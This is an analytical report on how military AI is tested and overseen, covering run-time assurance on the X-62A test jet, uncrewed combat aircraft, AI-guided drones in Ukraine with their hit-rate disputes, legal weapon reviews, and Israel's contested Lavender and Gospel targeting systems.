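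*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the standard design, the Simplex architecture. A primary controller, which may be a neural network that nobody has fully verified, proposes a command. A monitor reads the aircraft's state and checks whether the aircraft is about to break a fixed limit. The command goes through unless the monitor detects this, in which case a switch disconnects the primary controller and connects a backup, which makes a simple manoeuvre that engineers have verified. F-16s already have a system of this kind to avoid hitting the ground. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. Engineers have to show that the monitor, the switch and the backup work, but they do not have to predict what the primary controller will do.

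The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches the limit. Suppose a jet is descending at 400 feet a second and the backup needs four seconds to slow the descent steadily to zero. The jet will lose another 800 feet, so the monitor has to act at least 800 feet above the minimum altitude. It therefore has to calculate whether the backup could still save the aircraft if it took over now.

On the X-62A, this protection consists of "safety trips", which engineers proved in the late 1990s. The trips monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disengages the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The pilot can also disengage the AI at any time. Gray said that after a trip, things still seem to be going wrong for a moment, then slowly improve.

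The 2022 upgrade did not change the safety trips. Each update to an agent weakened the evidence from its earlier flights, but the evidence for the safety trips remained valid because their software and the type of aircraft had stayed the same. This made frequent updates to the agents acceptable. Gray called the agents "completely unproven", yet the school rated every test "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16.

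In September 2024 the school tested a newer form of run-time assurance, which Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe in detail. A safety trip takes control all at once, while their system, Guardrails, takes it gradually. It first simulates the backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees, from the aircraft's present state. It calculates a margin h, which is roughly the closest the aircraft would come to any limit during that manoeuvre. It then mixes the two commands:

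command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−β·max(0, h))

The number β sets how close to the limit the system begins to act. If β were 0.01 per foot, the backup would have less than 1% of the control at a margin of 500 feet, 37% at 100 feet and all of it at zero. The pilot, whether a person or an AI agent, would have the rest.

In the trials, a human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, which included an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a boundary on the map and a maximum load of 4 g. Guardrails completed all 14 test points in five flights, although the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against the floor. The load also exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the mathematical model assumed. Singletary and colleagues stress that their guarantees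 depend on this model, which treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind.

Fourteen trials without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 19% if the trials were random. These were deliberately hard, which makes them more informative than 14 ordinary flights, but no AI agent was flying. Singletary also runs a company that sells safety software for robots. The Department of Defense (2026) nevertheless lists the general approach, run-time assurance, among the recommended methods in its guidebook for testing autonomous systems during development.

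### The flights of 2022 to 2024

ACE had planned to fly its agents on smaller aircraft first but skipped that phase, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The X-62A made 12 flights with AI agents between 1 and 16 December 2022. ACE shared these flights with an Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) programme, whose agents fought simulated opponents beyond visual range. Engineers could switch between the two programmes' software in minutes.

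By the official count, ACE made 21 test flights up to September 2023, during which the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In September the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The agent began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and finally flew nose to nose with the other jet. The two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, fast enough to cover that distance in 1.1 seconds. Hefron would not tell reporters who won, because the results were classified.

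Kohler reports that the safety pilots did not use their switch during these dogfights. Hefron said they had never needed to take control from the AI in the earlier flights either. Josh Wallin, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, gave a different account in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. He said many of the new manoeuvres that had excited people in simulation made the test pilots shut off the autonomy and end the test.

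Hefron ran the programme, while Wallin described it from outside. Their accounts could both be accurate if the pilots ended some tests because they disliked a manoeuvre, without thinking the aircraft was in danger. The figure of zero interventions is most reliable for the September dogfights, because Air Force officials stated it directly for those tests. It also covers only the pilots' own decisions. Kohler does not give the number of automatic safety trips, which would show more about how often the agents approached a limit.

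In May 2024, U.S. Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the front seat while AI agents responded to a simulated threat. Neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls, according to the Air Force's *SECAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*.

### Where flight differed from simulation

DARPA reported "some differences" between the first flights and the simulations. In one example from Shield AI, its agent closed in too aggressively when trying for a gun shot, which made the engagement hard to carry out with real aircraft. The test pilots suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to the distance from the opponent. Engineers built this rule into the training, and the agent became more precise and safer in later tests.

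*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) shows how such gaps arise with a small aircraft. The interceptor at first failed in real flight, either because its controller behaved differently outside the simulator or because it could not see the target well enough. To find out which, the researchers replaced the camera input with the position of a virtual target, and the aircraft then intercepted successfully. Its flights still differed from the simulation, where each engagement had stopped when the interceptor reached the target. In the air, the aircraft flew on through the virtual target and then turned sharply to find it again. Some early flights had also supplied data to the controller only 10 to 20 times a second, although it had trained on data supplied 40 to 50 times a second.

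In each case, the designers had left something out of the simulator, and the agent had learned to act without it. These are not coding errors in the usual sense, and no number of additional simulated flights would have revealed the omissions.

Developers of self-driving cars have had the same experience on public roads. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argues in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026) that real-world testing is essential for finding latent failures, which stay hidden until the right conditions occur. She expects AI weapons to have many of the cars' reliability problems, including poor handling of uncertainty. She warns that relying on simulation alone could lead to catastrophic oversights, and she wants governments to build physical test ranges for AI.

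Car companies also keep testing after a car is on the road. The National Academies describe fleets that continually collect data, which engineers use to retrain the models. Some cars selectively save recordings of moments when the AI and the driver disagree. The X-62A's pilots had a similar role, since engineers used their objections to decide what to change. But a car company can collect disagreements from a whole fleet, while the Air Force had one X-62A. The Academies judged in 2023 that the Air Force was not prepared for this continuous cycle of data collection and retraining. Commercial systems for managing the cycle are usually designed for a constant, fast data connection, which military units in combat often lack.

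### How engineers, pilots and safety staff shared the decision

An agent had to satisfy several groups before and during a flight. Company engineers tested it against their benchmarks. James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, said agents moved to live flights only after simulations showed they were routinely safe. The school's students had a major part in designing the tests. The flight rules required everyone to break off below 10,000 feet or within 1,000 feet of another aircraft, and the safety pilot could disengage the AI for any reason. Engineers and pilots then discussed the flight and decided what to change before the next one.

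Each group could see things the others would have missed. Engineers could tell whether the software was working as designed, but it took a pilot to notice that a technically successful approach would be unmanageable in a real fight. The safety staff set limits that applied even to manoeuvres the engineers and pilots both thought were clever. In the Patriot programme, by contrast, users gave their views late and nobody had to act on evidence about human performance.

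An unfamiliar manoeuvre may be dangerous, or it may be an improvement that no human pilot has thought of, so engineers who remove everything pilots dislike may also remove the advantage they wanted from AI. Wallin's *Safe and Effective* (CNAS, 2025) recommends involving operators early and designing agents that can explain their choices, so that testers can judge a new tactic before rejecting it. Mark Kelly, who formerly headed Air Combat Command, insisted that fighter pilots be satisfied with uncrewed aircraft because he expected pilots to resist flying with machines they did not trust.

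### What the flights left untested

The X-62A's record is mostly about flight safety. Its agents fought in controlled airspace with simulated weapons, against opponents that were simulated or flew under agreed safety rules. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that testing at that time did not include real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. It also describes the X-62A as too expensive and slow to be the main testbed for a planned fleet of more than a thousand uncrewed aircraft.

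The Pentagon tested whether agents followed what it called ethical requirements. These covered combat training rules, the zones in which an agent could use weapons and the need for a clear line of fire. But in a dogfight exercise everyone knows which aircraft is the opponent, so the agents never had to decide whether an unknown aircraft was hostile, civilian or friendly. Patriot's errors in 2003 were of this kind, and limits on speed, altitude or g would not have prevented any of them.

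Run-time assurance is hard to extend to targeting because it needs a reliable measurement and a safe fallback action. An altimeter measures altitude reliably, but no instrument measures whether an aircraft is hostile. A monitor that used the same sensors as the AI could make the same mistake. In flight, the backup can usually level off or turn away. A weapon can hold fire, but that is dangerous when a real missile is approaching, as Patriot crews knew. Engineers can still enforce simpler rules, such as a boundary outside which a weapon will not fire. Some developers want similar executable constraints on AI agents in command and control.

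The safety pilot is another part of the method that would be absent in war. Kendall said in December 2023 that AI would react so much faster than people that "if a human being is in the loop, you will lose", though he still thought people could supervise. He estimated that the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act. If he is right about the speed of future combat, a supervisor would often be too late to correct an agent, and the automatic monitor would have to do more of the work it shared with the safety pilot on the X-62A.

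### New sensors and more aircraft

Since 2024 the Air Force has filled some of these gaps. In early 2026 Lockheed Martin reported that its agent had practised evading missiles in more than 100 test points on the X-62A. Engineers updated the agent within hours, and the students gave feedback on software that monitors how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its simulated performance. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) notes that the company did not make clear whether it had gone through the cycle of training and flying once or repeatedly.

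In April 2026, an agent used a real infrared sensor to find and intercept a T-38 jet. It made 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). The company does not give the number of attempts, so a success rate cannot be calculated from these figures. The U.S. Air Force's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that, in a parallel project, the school tested stronger safety rules and installed another developer's agent.

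The Air Force has also begun to move beyond a single test aircraft. In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a new autonomy kit that leaves the jet's core software unchanged. A pilot remains on board and can take over with a switch. DARPA plans to use several of these F-16s to test agents that fight in groups beyond visual range. Valpiani, by then a DARPA programme manager, said that many hard questions remained about how well AI would perform in the confusion of war and how far it could be trusted.

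### Uncrewed combat aircraft

Kendall has said ACE's success contributed to his decision to go ahead with Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. The Air Force wants 500 ready for combat by 2032. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October.

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* reports that General Atomics traced the accident to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The autopilot was a new design, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. On the X-62A, the new software had run above a layer of protection that engineers had trusted for decades. A new aircraft has no protection with such a long record, and a monitor that used the same wrong weight might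 also have misjudged whether the aircraft could recover.

The aircraft had no pilot aboard, and the crash injured nobody. General Atomics changed the software and resumed flying. CNAS recommends that the Pentagon adapt its test safety rules to reflect the lower risk to people when an aircraft flies without a pilot. Testers could then try conditions too dangerous for a crewed aircraft, provided that they can accept losing some aircraft.

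The Air Force awarded both companies production contracts in June 2026. A month later, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026) reported the first missile launch from either type, in which a YFQ-44A fired an inert missile at a digital target. In October, an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A general instructions in flight, and its software worked out the manoeuvres. The Air Force said it would use the data for further developmental testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. The Air Force had therefore ordered production while developers were still testing basic functions, and after the Pentagon had cut the staff of its independent testing office.

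Officials say only a human operator can decide to release a weapon. But in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), General Dale White says the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Under Directive 3000.09, such a weapon is semi-autonomous only if those parameters specify particular aircraft as targets, not just a type of target.

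At the end of November 2026, a YFQ-42A fired a missile for the first time, launching it from an internal weapons bay (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*). The missile's target was also digital (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). These launches helped engineers check the link between operator, aircraft and missile, but because the targets were digital, nobody had to tell an enemy aircraft from a friendly one.

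## Drones in Ukraine that steer themselves to the target

The American AI aircraft that launched missiles in 2026 fired at digital targets, but soldiers in Ukraine send AI-guided drones at real vehicles. Much of the evidence on whether these drones work comes from combat. More than 200 Ukrainian companies make them, according to LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) ("Brave1 Explains How It Tests Drone Guidance on Moving Ground Targets").

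Most of these companies are trying to solve the problem of drones losing their radio link. A pilot flies a first-person-view (FPV) drone by watching the picture from its camera, and both the picture and the pilot's commands travel by radio. Jamming can cut this link, especially near the target, where the drone flies low and close to enemy jammers. With terminal guidance, a small onboard computer steers the drone for the last part of the flight, so the drone no longer needs the link.

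### How terminal guidance works

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a demonstration by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company whose drone dozens of military units already use. A pilot flew the drone towards a car that an employee was driving, and selected the car. When a red flash on the monitor showed that the software had locked on, the pilot let go of the control stick and the drone flew itself to the car. The software can steer the drone over the last 500 metres.

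Broadly, tracking software stores what the selected part of the picture looks like and finds the closest match in each new picture from the camera. If the match drifts left, the software steers left, and it repeats this many times a second. Some drones also carry a neural network trained to recognize vehicles, which can help them find the target again after smoke or trees hide it. The Fourth Law's network uses hours of combat footage. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman points out in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that such software compares images and adjusts the controls, but does not understand the situation as an operator does.

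At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, so the pilot's decision is still recent when the drone strikes. But if jamming has cut the link, nobody can call the drone off when a soldier at the target surrenders or a civilian car pulls up beside it. The tracker could also switch to a similar vehicle nearby. Testers can check for that by driving two similar vehicles past each other.

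Other software searches for targets itself. An operator sends the drone to an area, and the software compares objects there with the kinds it has learned. Suppose a drone passes over 50 civilian lorries and one military lorry, and its software recognises 95% of military lorries but mistakes 2% of civilian ones for military. On average, it will pick out about one lorry of each kind. A pilot who looks at each vehicle before locking on can reject many of the civilian ones. Without the pilot, the share of its targets that are civilian depends heavily on the traffic below, so a good score on test images is not enough to predict it.

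In Directive 3000.09's terms, lock-on drones are semi-autonomous and searching drones are autonomous, although both use much the same technology. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that image recognition lets a drone navigate, choose a target or fly towards one without a human.

### What each side was using by late 2026

Ukrainian forces widely used lock-on guidance. In September 2026, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reported in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that units were using more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems for strikes. The ministry maintains that a human still makes the decision to strike.

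There is less evidence about drones that search for targets. The best candidate is the Hornet, an attack drone with a range of more than 200 kilometres from the US company Perennial Autonomy. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, reports that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. Both claims come from an unnamed defence source. The defence publisher Janes lists the Hornet as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously, but the listing doesn't show how often a person had already chosen the target. A Russian security source, however, told the state agency TASS that most Ukrainian drones fly to their targets along pre-programmed routes and that people still control some of the drones sent against the most valuable targets.

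Operators also still have a role in some highly automated weapons. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* describes an interceptor that destroyed a Shahed, a Russian long-range attack drone, after software had handled 95% of the engagement.

In late 2025, Serhiy Beskrestnov, a consultant to Ukraine's forces, examined a captured Russian drone that could find and attack targets on its own. Ukraine could not jam it because it neither sent nor received signals, according to the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*. Russia had therefore built such a weapon and flown it in the war, but one captured drone does not show how many there were or how well they chose their targets.

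Forecasts have also been unreliable. Azhnyuk told the BBC that thousands of highly autonomous systems could be in place by the end of 2026. In October 2026 he still described drones that designate their own targets as "some years in the future".

### Hit rates in trials and in combat

In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, a government-backed defence innovation cluster, announced the results of their first large test of AI guidance under a single scenario. Drones from seven companies had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. A company passed if it hit the target in two of three attempts. Six passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

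With a common test, buyers can compare products without relying on each maker's own demonstration. But the pass mark was low. If a drone hits with probability p, it passes with probability

3p² − 2p³

A drone that hits its target half the time would have a 50% chance of passing the test. If all seven products were that poor, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that six or more passed. The test involved at most 21 launches in total, and the ministry's announcement mentions no jamming, decoys or civilian traffic. The announcement came after units had begun using dozens of these systems in combat.

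Cost is a weaker excuse for small tests with these drones than with missiles. *Ukraine just put AI into its FPV drones and they're already winning*, an article from the Ukrainian state-run outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that an FPV drone with The Fourth Law's guidance module costs $448. The 299 error-free launches needed to show an error rate below 1% would therefore cost about $134,000, or less if some drones flown without warheads could be reused. The bigger obstacles in wartime are that testing takes time and skilled crews, and that front-line units would have to wait for the drones it uses.

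The fullest figures that don't come from a manufacturer are for the HX-2, a strike drone made by the German company Helsing. Helsing (2026) states that hit rates were at or very close to 100% in military tests in Germany, the UK and Kenya. In Ukraine, the drone reached its target in five of 14 deployments, or 36%, according to German defence ministry information seen by Politico (article in ECCI's *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine*, 2026). Most failures had technical causes, including unstable video and limited ability to acquire targets. Militarnyi's *WELT* attributes the same figures to a Ukrainian document that the German ministry received.

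Bloomberg had already reported that Ukraine was holding off on further orders. Its sources said the drones had trouble taking off and lacked some of the AI components meant for autonomous control, according to European Pravda's *Media* (2026). They also said that jamming cut the drones' links with operators, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026). Onboard guidance is supposed to solve that problem, so if the components were missing, the 36% is weak evidence of how well Helsing's AI guides a drone.

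Helsing rejects the claim of frequent take-off failures. It says more than six Ukrainian units have asked for the HX-2, and that the unit that tested it wanted over 1,000 more. It also argues that the Ukrainian sample is too small for reliable conclusions and that lower hit rates are not unusual in combat. The sample is small enough that, if the launches were independent, five hits in 14 would be compatible, at the 95% level, with a true hit rate anywhere between 13% and 65%. But even 65% is far below the rates Helsing gives for its trials.

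Later in 2026 the HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in an exercise in Lithuania, according to razomua.media's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania*. If the drone had been equally likely to hit its target in Lithuania and in Ukraine, it would do this much better in Lithuania by chance only about 3 times in 1,000. Something must have changed, such as the conditions, the crews or the version of the drone.

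There are similar disputes about American drones. Ukraine's security service stopped using Anduril's Altius in 2024 because the drones lost communication under jamming and missed their targets, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*. Anduril says its drones have hit a significant number of Russian targets. Britain, which is paying for more of them, says Ukraine's navy is satisfied, DroneXL (2025) reports. Both services may be right, since jamming could well be weaker over the Black Sea than at the front. Anduril also told Reuters that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours in tests, demonstrations and deployments, but flight hours don't measure how often it hits its target.

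### What combat results can and cannot establish

Combat is good at exposing faults because it provides conditions that testers struggle to recreate, such as real jamming, tired crews and an enemy who adapts. One well-documented failure is enough to show that a fault exists. The HX-2 had earned near-perfect test scores in three countries, but crews in Ukraine ran into problems with it in only 14 deployments.

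Estimating how often a weapon fails is much harder, because it requires counting every launch. Ukraine's ministry reported in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year, but it did not give the number of launches. If launches had increased twentyfold, the hit rate would have halved.

Misses also tend to go unrecorded. Suppose crews launch 100 drones, hit 40 targets, and report every hit but only half of the misses. The records will show 40 hits in 70 launches, a rate of 57% instead of 40%. Ukrainian crews have a reason to report hits because they earn "e-points" for them, which they can exchange for drones and equipment. UNITED24 Media puts the value of a point at about $242 and reports that crews flying the upgraded AI drones earn extra. This could encourage crews to credit AI guidance with a hit, and they may earn nothing for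 describing a miss carefully.

Crews also decide when to use the guidance. It will look better than it is if they use it mostly on open roads in good weather, and worse if they save it for heavily jammed targets that they could not otherwise reach. Deciding at random whether to use it on some launches would allow a fair comparison, but few commanders would leave that choice to chance when their own troops are in danger.

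Harm to civilians is even harder to count. An attack drone destroys its own camera when it hits, so the result has to be observed by other means. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, cites research by Hathaway and Khan, who found that US forces' assessments of their past attacks received too few resources and often had incomplete data. Kwik adds that most such assessments measure whether the attack achieved its military aim and rarely account for civilians.

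Without such records, outsiders cannot check accusations either. *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet* ("An Expert Explains How American Hornet Drones Find Their Targets"; Feshchuk, 2026), from the Russian state outlet Vesti, quotes the head of a Russian drone centre, who alleges that the Hornet's AI targets civilian buses. He offers no evidence and belongs to one of the warring sides, but a published hit rate could not refute him, because striking a targeted bus would also count as a hit.

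### When an update should reopen the legal review

Combat data also lead to frequent software changes. Wood and Hamilton write that Ukraine has adapted platforms, software and tactics within days. Article 36 does not specify how much a weapon has to change before it counts as new and needs another legal review.

Governments use different tests to decide when a changed weapon needs another review. A US directive on the law of war requires a review of every new or modified weapon, according to Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. Britain repeats its review when a system's use or capability changes. The Pentagon must repeat its senior review of autonomous weapons if a variant's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those officials approved. People can still disagree about which differences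 are substantial. Pump Court Chambers' *The weapon that changes after you field it* calls the threshold an open question and tells developers to expect a continuing series of reviews.

A reasonable rule would require a new review whenever a change could affect whom or what the weapon hits. Adding a new kind of target, moving from open fields to towns, or switching from lock-on to searching for targets would need one, even if the programmers changed only a few lines of code, but a fix to the battery display would not.

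Retraining is harder to classify. Kwik thinks people often overstate the danger of altering individual weights, the learned numbers in a network, because doing so does not fundamentally change the network's behaviour. Wood and Hamilton warn that small changes to a large model's data or training can significantly change how it behaves. Testers could check whether an update had changed the system's behaviour by running the old and new versions on the same scenes, including many with civilians. If the new version made different mistakes, the lawyers would have to repeat their review.

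### Kwik's iterative assessment

The Dutch legal scholar Jonathan Kwik argues that a weapon may need another review even when nothing about it has changed. In his imaginary example, autonomous drones kill several civilians during a month-long operation because the software misreads a pattern on their traditional clothing. The error occurs only from a certain viewing angle, and the tests missed it even though they included typical regional dress. Kwik calls the discovery of a flaw that was there from the start an "epistemic transformation".

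Most rules for repeating a review would not apply here, because they take effect only when the weapon is modified or its use changes. Belgium's procedure, which Kwik quotes, comes closer to applying, because it requires a new evaluation if relevant information becomes available after the first one.

Under Kwik's "iterative review", lawyers would treat each approval as provisional. They would keep collecting data from the field after the weapon enters service, without waiting for complaints, and could revise the approval at once. In the clothing case, they might forbid the drones only in regions where people wear such patterns, rather than withdraw the approval.

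Changing an approval could still take longer than the month in which Kwik's drones do their harm, so he also wants commanders to monitor results themselves and share them with each other and their superiors. Suppose the error rate in tests was one wrong target per 1,000 launches, and ten platoons each make 50 launches and hit one wrong target. To each platoon this looks like bad luck, since even at the tested rate a platoon would have about a 5% chance of at least one mistake in 50 launches. Together they have made 10 mistakes in 500 launches, 20 times the expected rate.

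Kwik would then leave commanders some choice. A commander might stop using the drone, or launch it only after reconnaissance has found no local civilians in the area. But a commander who checked only that nobody was wearing patterned clothing would be acting unreasonably, because at that point the reports would show only that the victims were local civilians, and any link to their clothing would be a guess.

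Kwik concedes that his proposal has drawbacks. Detailed tracking of civilian harm takes aircraft and staff away from other work, and current law probably does not require reviews after a weapon has entered service. The proposal also does not protect the first victims. Kwik extends it to software that recommends targets, on the disputed assumption that such software needs a legal review.

Kwik suggests that weapons log their inputs and outputs, like an aircraft's flight recorder, but an FPV attack drone usually destroys its log when it explodes. To preserve the log, the drone would have to transmit it before impact, over the same link that jamming cuts. Units could at least keep the recording up to lock-on, which shows what the pilot chose, and send a second drone to film some of the strikes.

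### Wood and Hamilton's advisers inside companies

Kwik wants the review to continue after fielding, whereas Wood and Hamilton want it to start earlier. They argue that if the review begins only when a weapon is ready to deploy, officials are left far behind the technology, and any defect reviewers find forces the company to rework every version built on the faulty one. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence firms to give input when the company wants it, so that the review runs alongside development.

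For example, an adviser could tell engineers that lawyers will need error rates for scenes with civilian vehicles, and the engineers could collect those data while the design is still easy to change. This would save time without lowering the standard. Wood and Hamilton reject cutting corners on legal compliance, and they accept that learned software would still be hard to test quickly even with less bureaucracy.

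The weak point is that companies would decide when to consult the advisers. A company that expects an unfavourable answer has a reason not to ask, and an adviser who depends on the company's goodwill may hesitate to give bad news. Independent reviewers would therefore still have to examine the evidence. Advisers in a company's office would learn little about failures at the front, so the scheme also needs something like Kwik's reporting.

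### How much assurance a country under attack needs

Azhnyuk argues that Ukraine might not survive without speed. He told NPR that Russia uses the same technologies, and that if it lets AI make decisions within microseconds while Ukraine waits minutes or hours for people, Ukraine will lose. After that, he said, "there's no way for us to argue about the ethics of AI". He sells such drones, but the argument doesn't depend on that. During every month of extra testing, soldiers fight with weapons that jamming can disable, and some of them die as a result. An imperfectly tested drone should be compared with what troops would use instead, which might be a jammed drone that comes down anywhere or artillery that scatters its shells.

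This is a good argument for fielding lock-on guidance early, because a pilot still chooses the target and the software flies the drone for only a few seconds. It also supports automatic interceptors, since a Shahed carries no people and gives defenders little time. It's much weaker for drones that search the ground for targets, because the main danger is that they pick the wrong one, and deciding faster doesn't reduce that danger.

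Some Ukrainian developers set a similar limit. DevDroid makes remotely controlled machine guns that detect and track people automatically but have no automatic firing option. A representative told the BBC that AI might fail to distinguish Ukrainian soldiers from Russians, who may be wearing the same uniform. The company could enable automatic fire but wants more experience from ground forces first. Here the wish to survive is a reason for more assurance, because the army's own soldiers are the first people at risk.

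International humanitarian law binds a defender as much as an aggressor. It requires only feasible precautions and judges commanders by what they could reasonably have known, so an army under attack may act on less information than one at peace. But recording a strike that went wrong is feasible at least sometimes, even in war, and ignoring a known pattern of errors is hard to excuse.

Russia could use Azhnyuk's reasoning too. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* calls rigorous review before deployment crucial but warns that states may become less willing to do it. If each side lowers its standards because it expects the other to, civilians bear more of the risk and neither side keeps its advantage for long. Ukraine cannot end such a race by itself while Russia is attacking it.

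Countries at peace have less of an excuse. In *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), who work on data science for the Dutch defence ministry, urge armed forces not to speed up deployment out of fear of falling behind other states. They argue that militaries must use AI responsibly to use it effectively, because those that do not understand a system cannot tell marketing from capability. In early 2026 Germany was planning to spend €267.7 million on 4,350 HX-2 drones and to pay 15% of the contract's value in advance. Officials told Politico that the defence ministry was taking the results from Ukraine into account. A trial of 299 launches, even if it destroyed every drone, would use about 7% of that order.

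## Lavender and Gospel: Israel's target recommendation systems in Gaza

Errors in software that recommends targets are harder to notice than a drone missing its target, because a bomb can land exactly where its crew aimed it and still hit the wrong family's home. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used two such decision-support systems in the war in Gaza that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender, according to Israeli officers who used it, scores people.

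*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, draws on interviews with six intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. The officers spoke anonymously, and the IDF denies central parts of their account. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully check such claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

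### How the two systems work

Abraham's sources said Lavender rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be active in the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Officers set a threshold, and people who score above it become potential targets.

Human Rights Watch (2024) thinks Lavender probably uses positive-unlabelled learning. It bases this on a February 2023 presentation by an officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, about either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. An ordinary classifier would learn from examples of both fighters and civilians. In positive-unlabelled learning, the developers have only a list of known fighters and many people whose status is unknown. The program finds features that are more common among the people on the list and scores everyone else by how closely they resemble them.

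Such a score is not yet a probability of being a fighter. Let c be the share of all fighters who are on the list. If the list is a random sample of fighters, then

chance of being a fighter = chance of being on the list / c

Suppose the model estimates a 20% chance that a man with a given profile is on the list of known fighters. If the list holds a quarter of all fighters, his chance of being a fighter is 80%, but if it holds half of them, his chance is 40%. Developers therefore have to estimate how many fighters they have never identified. They also need the fighters on the list to resemble the ones they are looking for. A senior officer told Abraham that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, so the known fighters probably differed from the thousands of junior ones the army wanted to find.

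Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data covered civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. A model trained on this data would treat some civil servants' communication patterns as signs of a fighter.

Nobody outside the IDF knows which features Lavender uses. A 2021 book by Unit 8200's commander, which describes a similar machine, suggests using membership of a chat group with a known militant and frequent changes of phone or address. The last two would be poor signs of militancy in this war, because people who flee change their address and often their phone. The war had displaced 1.7 million people in Gaza within two months, according to UN figures in +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*.

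Less is public about Gospel. The IDF (2024, last updated October 2026) describes a tool that combines large datasets and suggests which physical objects an analyst should investigate for links to an armed group. The IDF first used it in operations in 2021. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that it also recommended the private homes of suspected operatives.

### From a score to an air strike

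In the IDF's account, an analyst independently examines the basis of each suggestion, using other sources where relevant, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. A commander, advised by specialists from several professions, then decides whether to strike and must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage in each case. The IDF describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that organises existing intelligence, and says a person's presence in it is never enough to make him a target. In its reply to The Guardian in April 2024, the IDF also denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one.

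Abraham's sources described a much shorter process in the first weeks of the war. At its peak, they said, Lavender marked 37,000 people as suspected militants, and officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the software had chosen someone. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, dozens of times a day, and checked only that the person was a man, because the armed groups' military wings have no women. Tracking software called Where's Daddy? then alerted officers when the target's phone entered his family home, and the air force bombed the house, usually at night. The IDF denied that a "kill list" existed.

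The two sides also disagree about civilian deaths. Two of the officers said the army allowed strikes on junior operatives that would kill up to 15 or 20 civilians each, without weighing individual cases. According to *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026), the IDF acknowledges using numerical thresholds but says the thresholds determined how senior the approving officer had to be, and that this officer still had to judge whether the harm would be excessive.

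Part of this conflict may arise because the IDF mostly describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did. A rule that analysts must check independently is not evidence that they did so under pressure.

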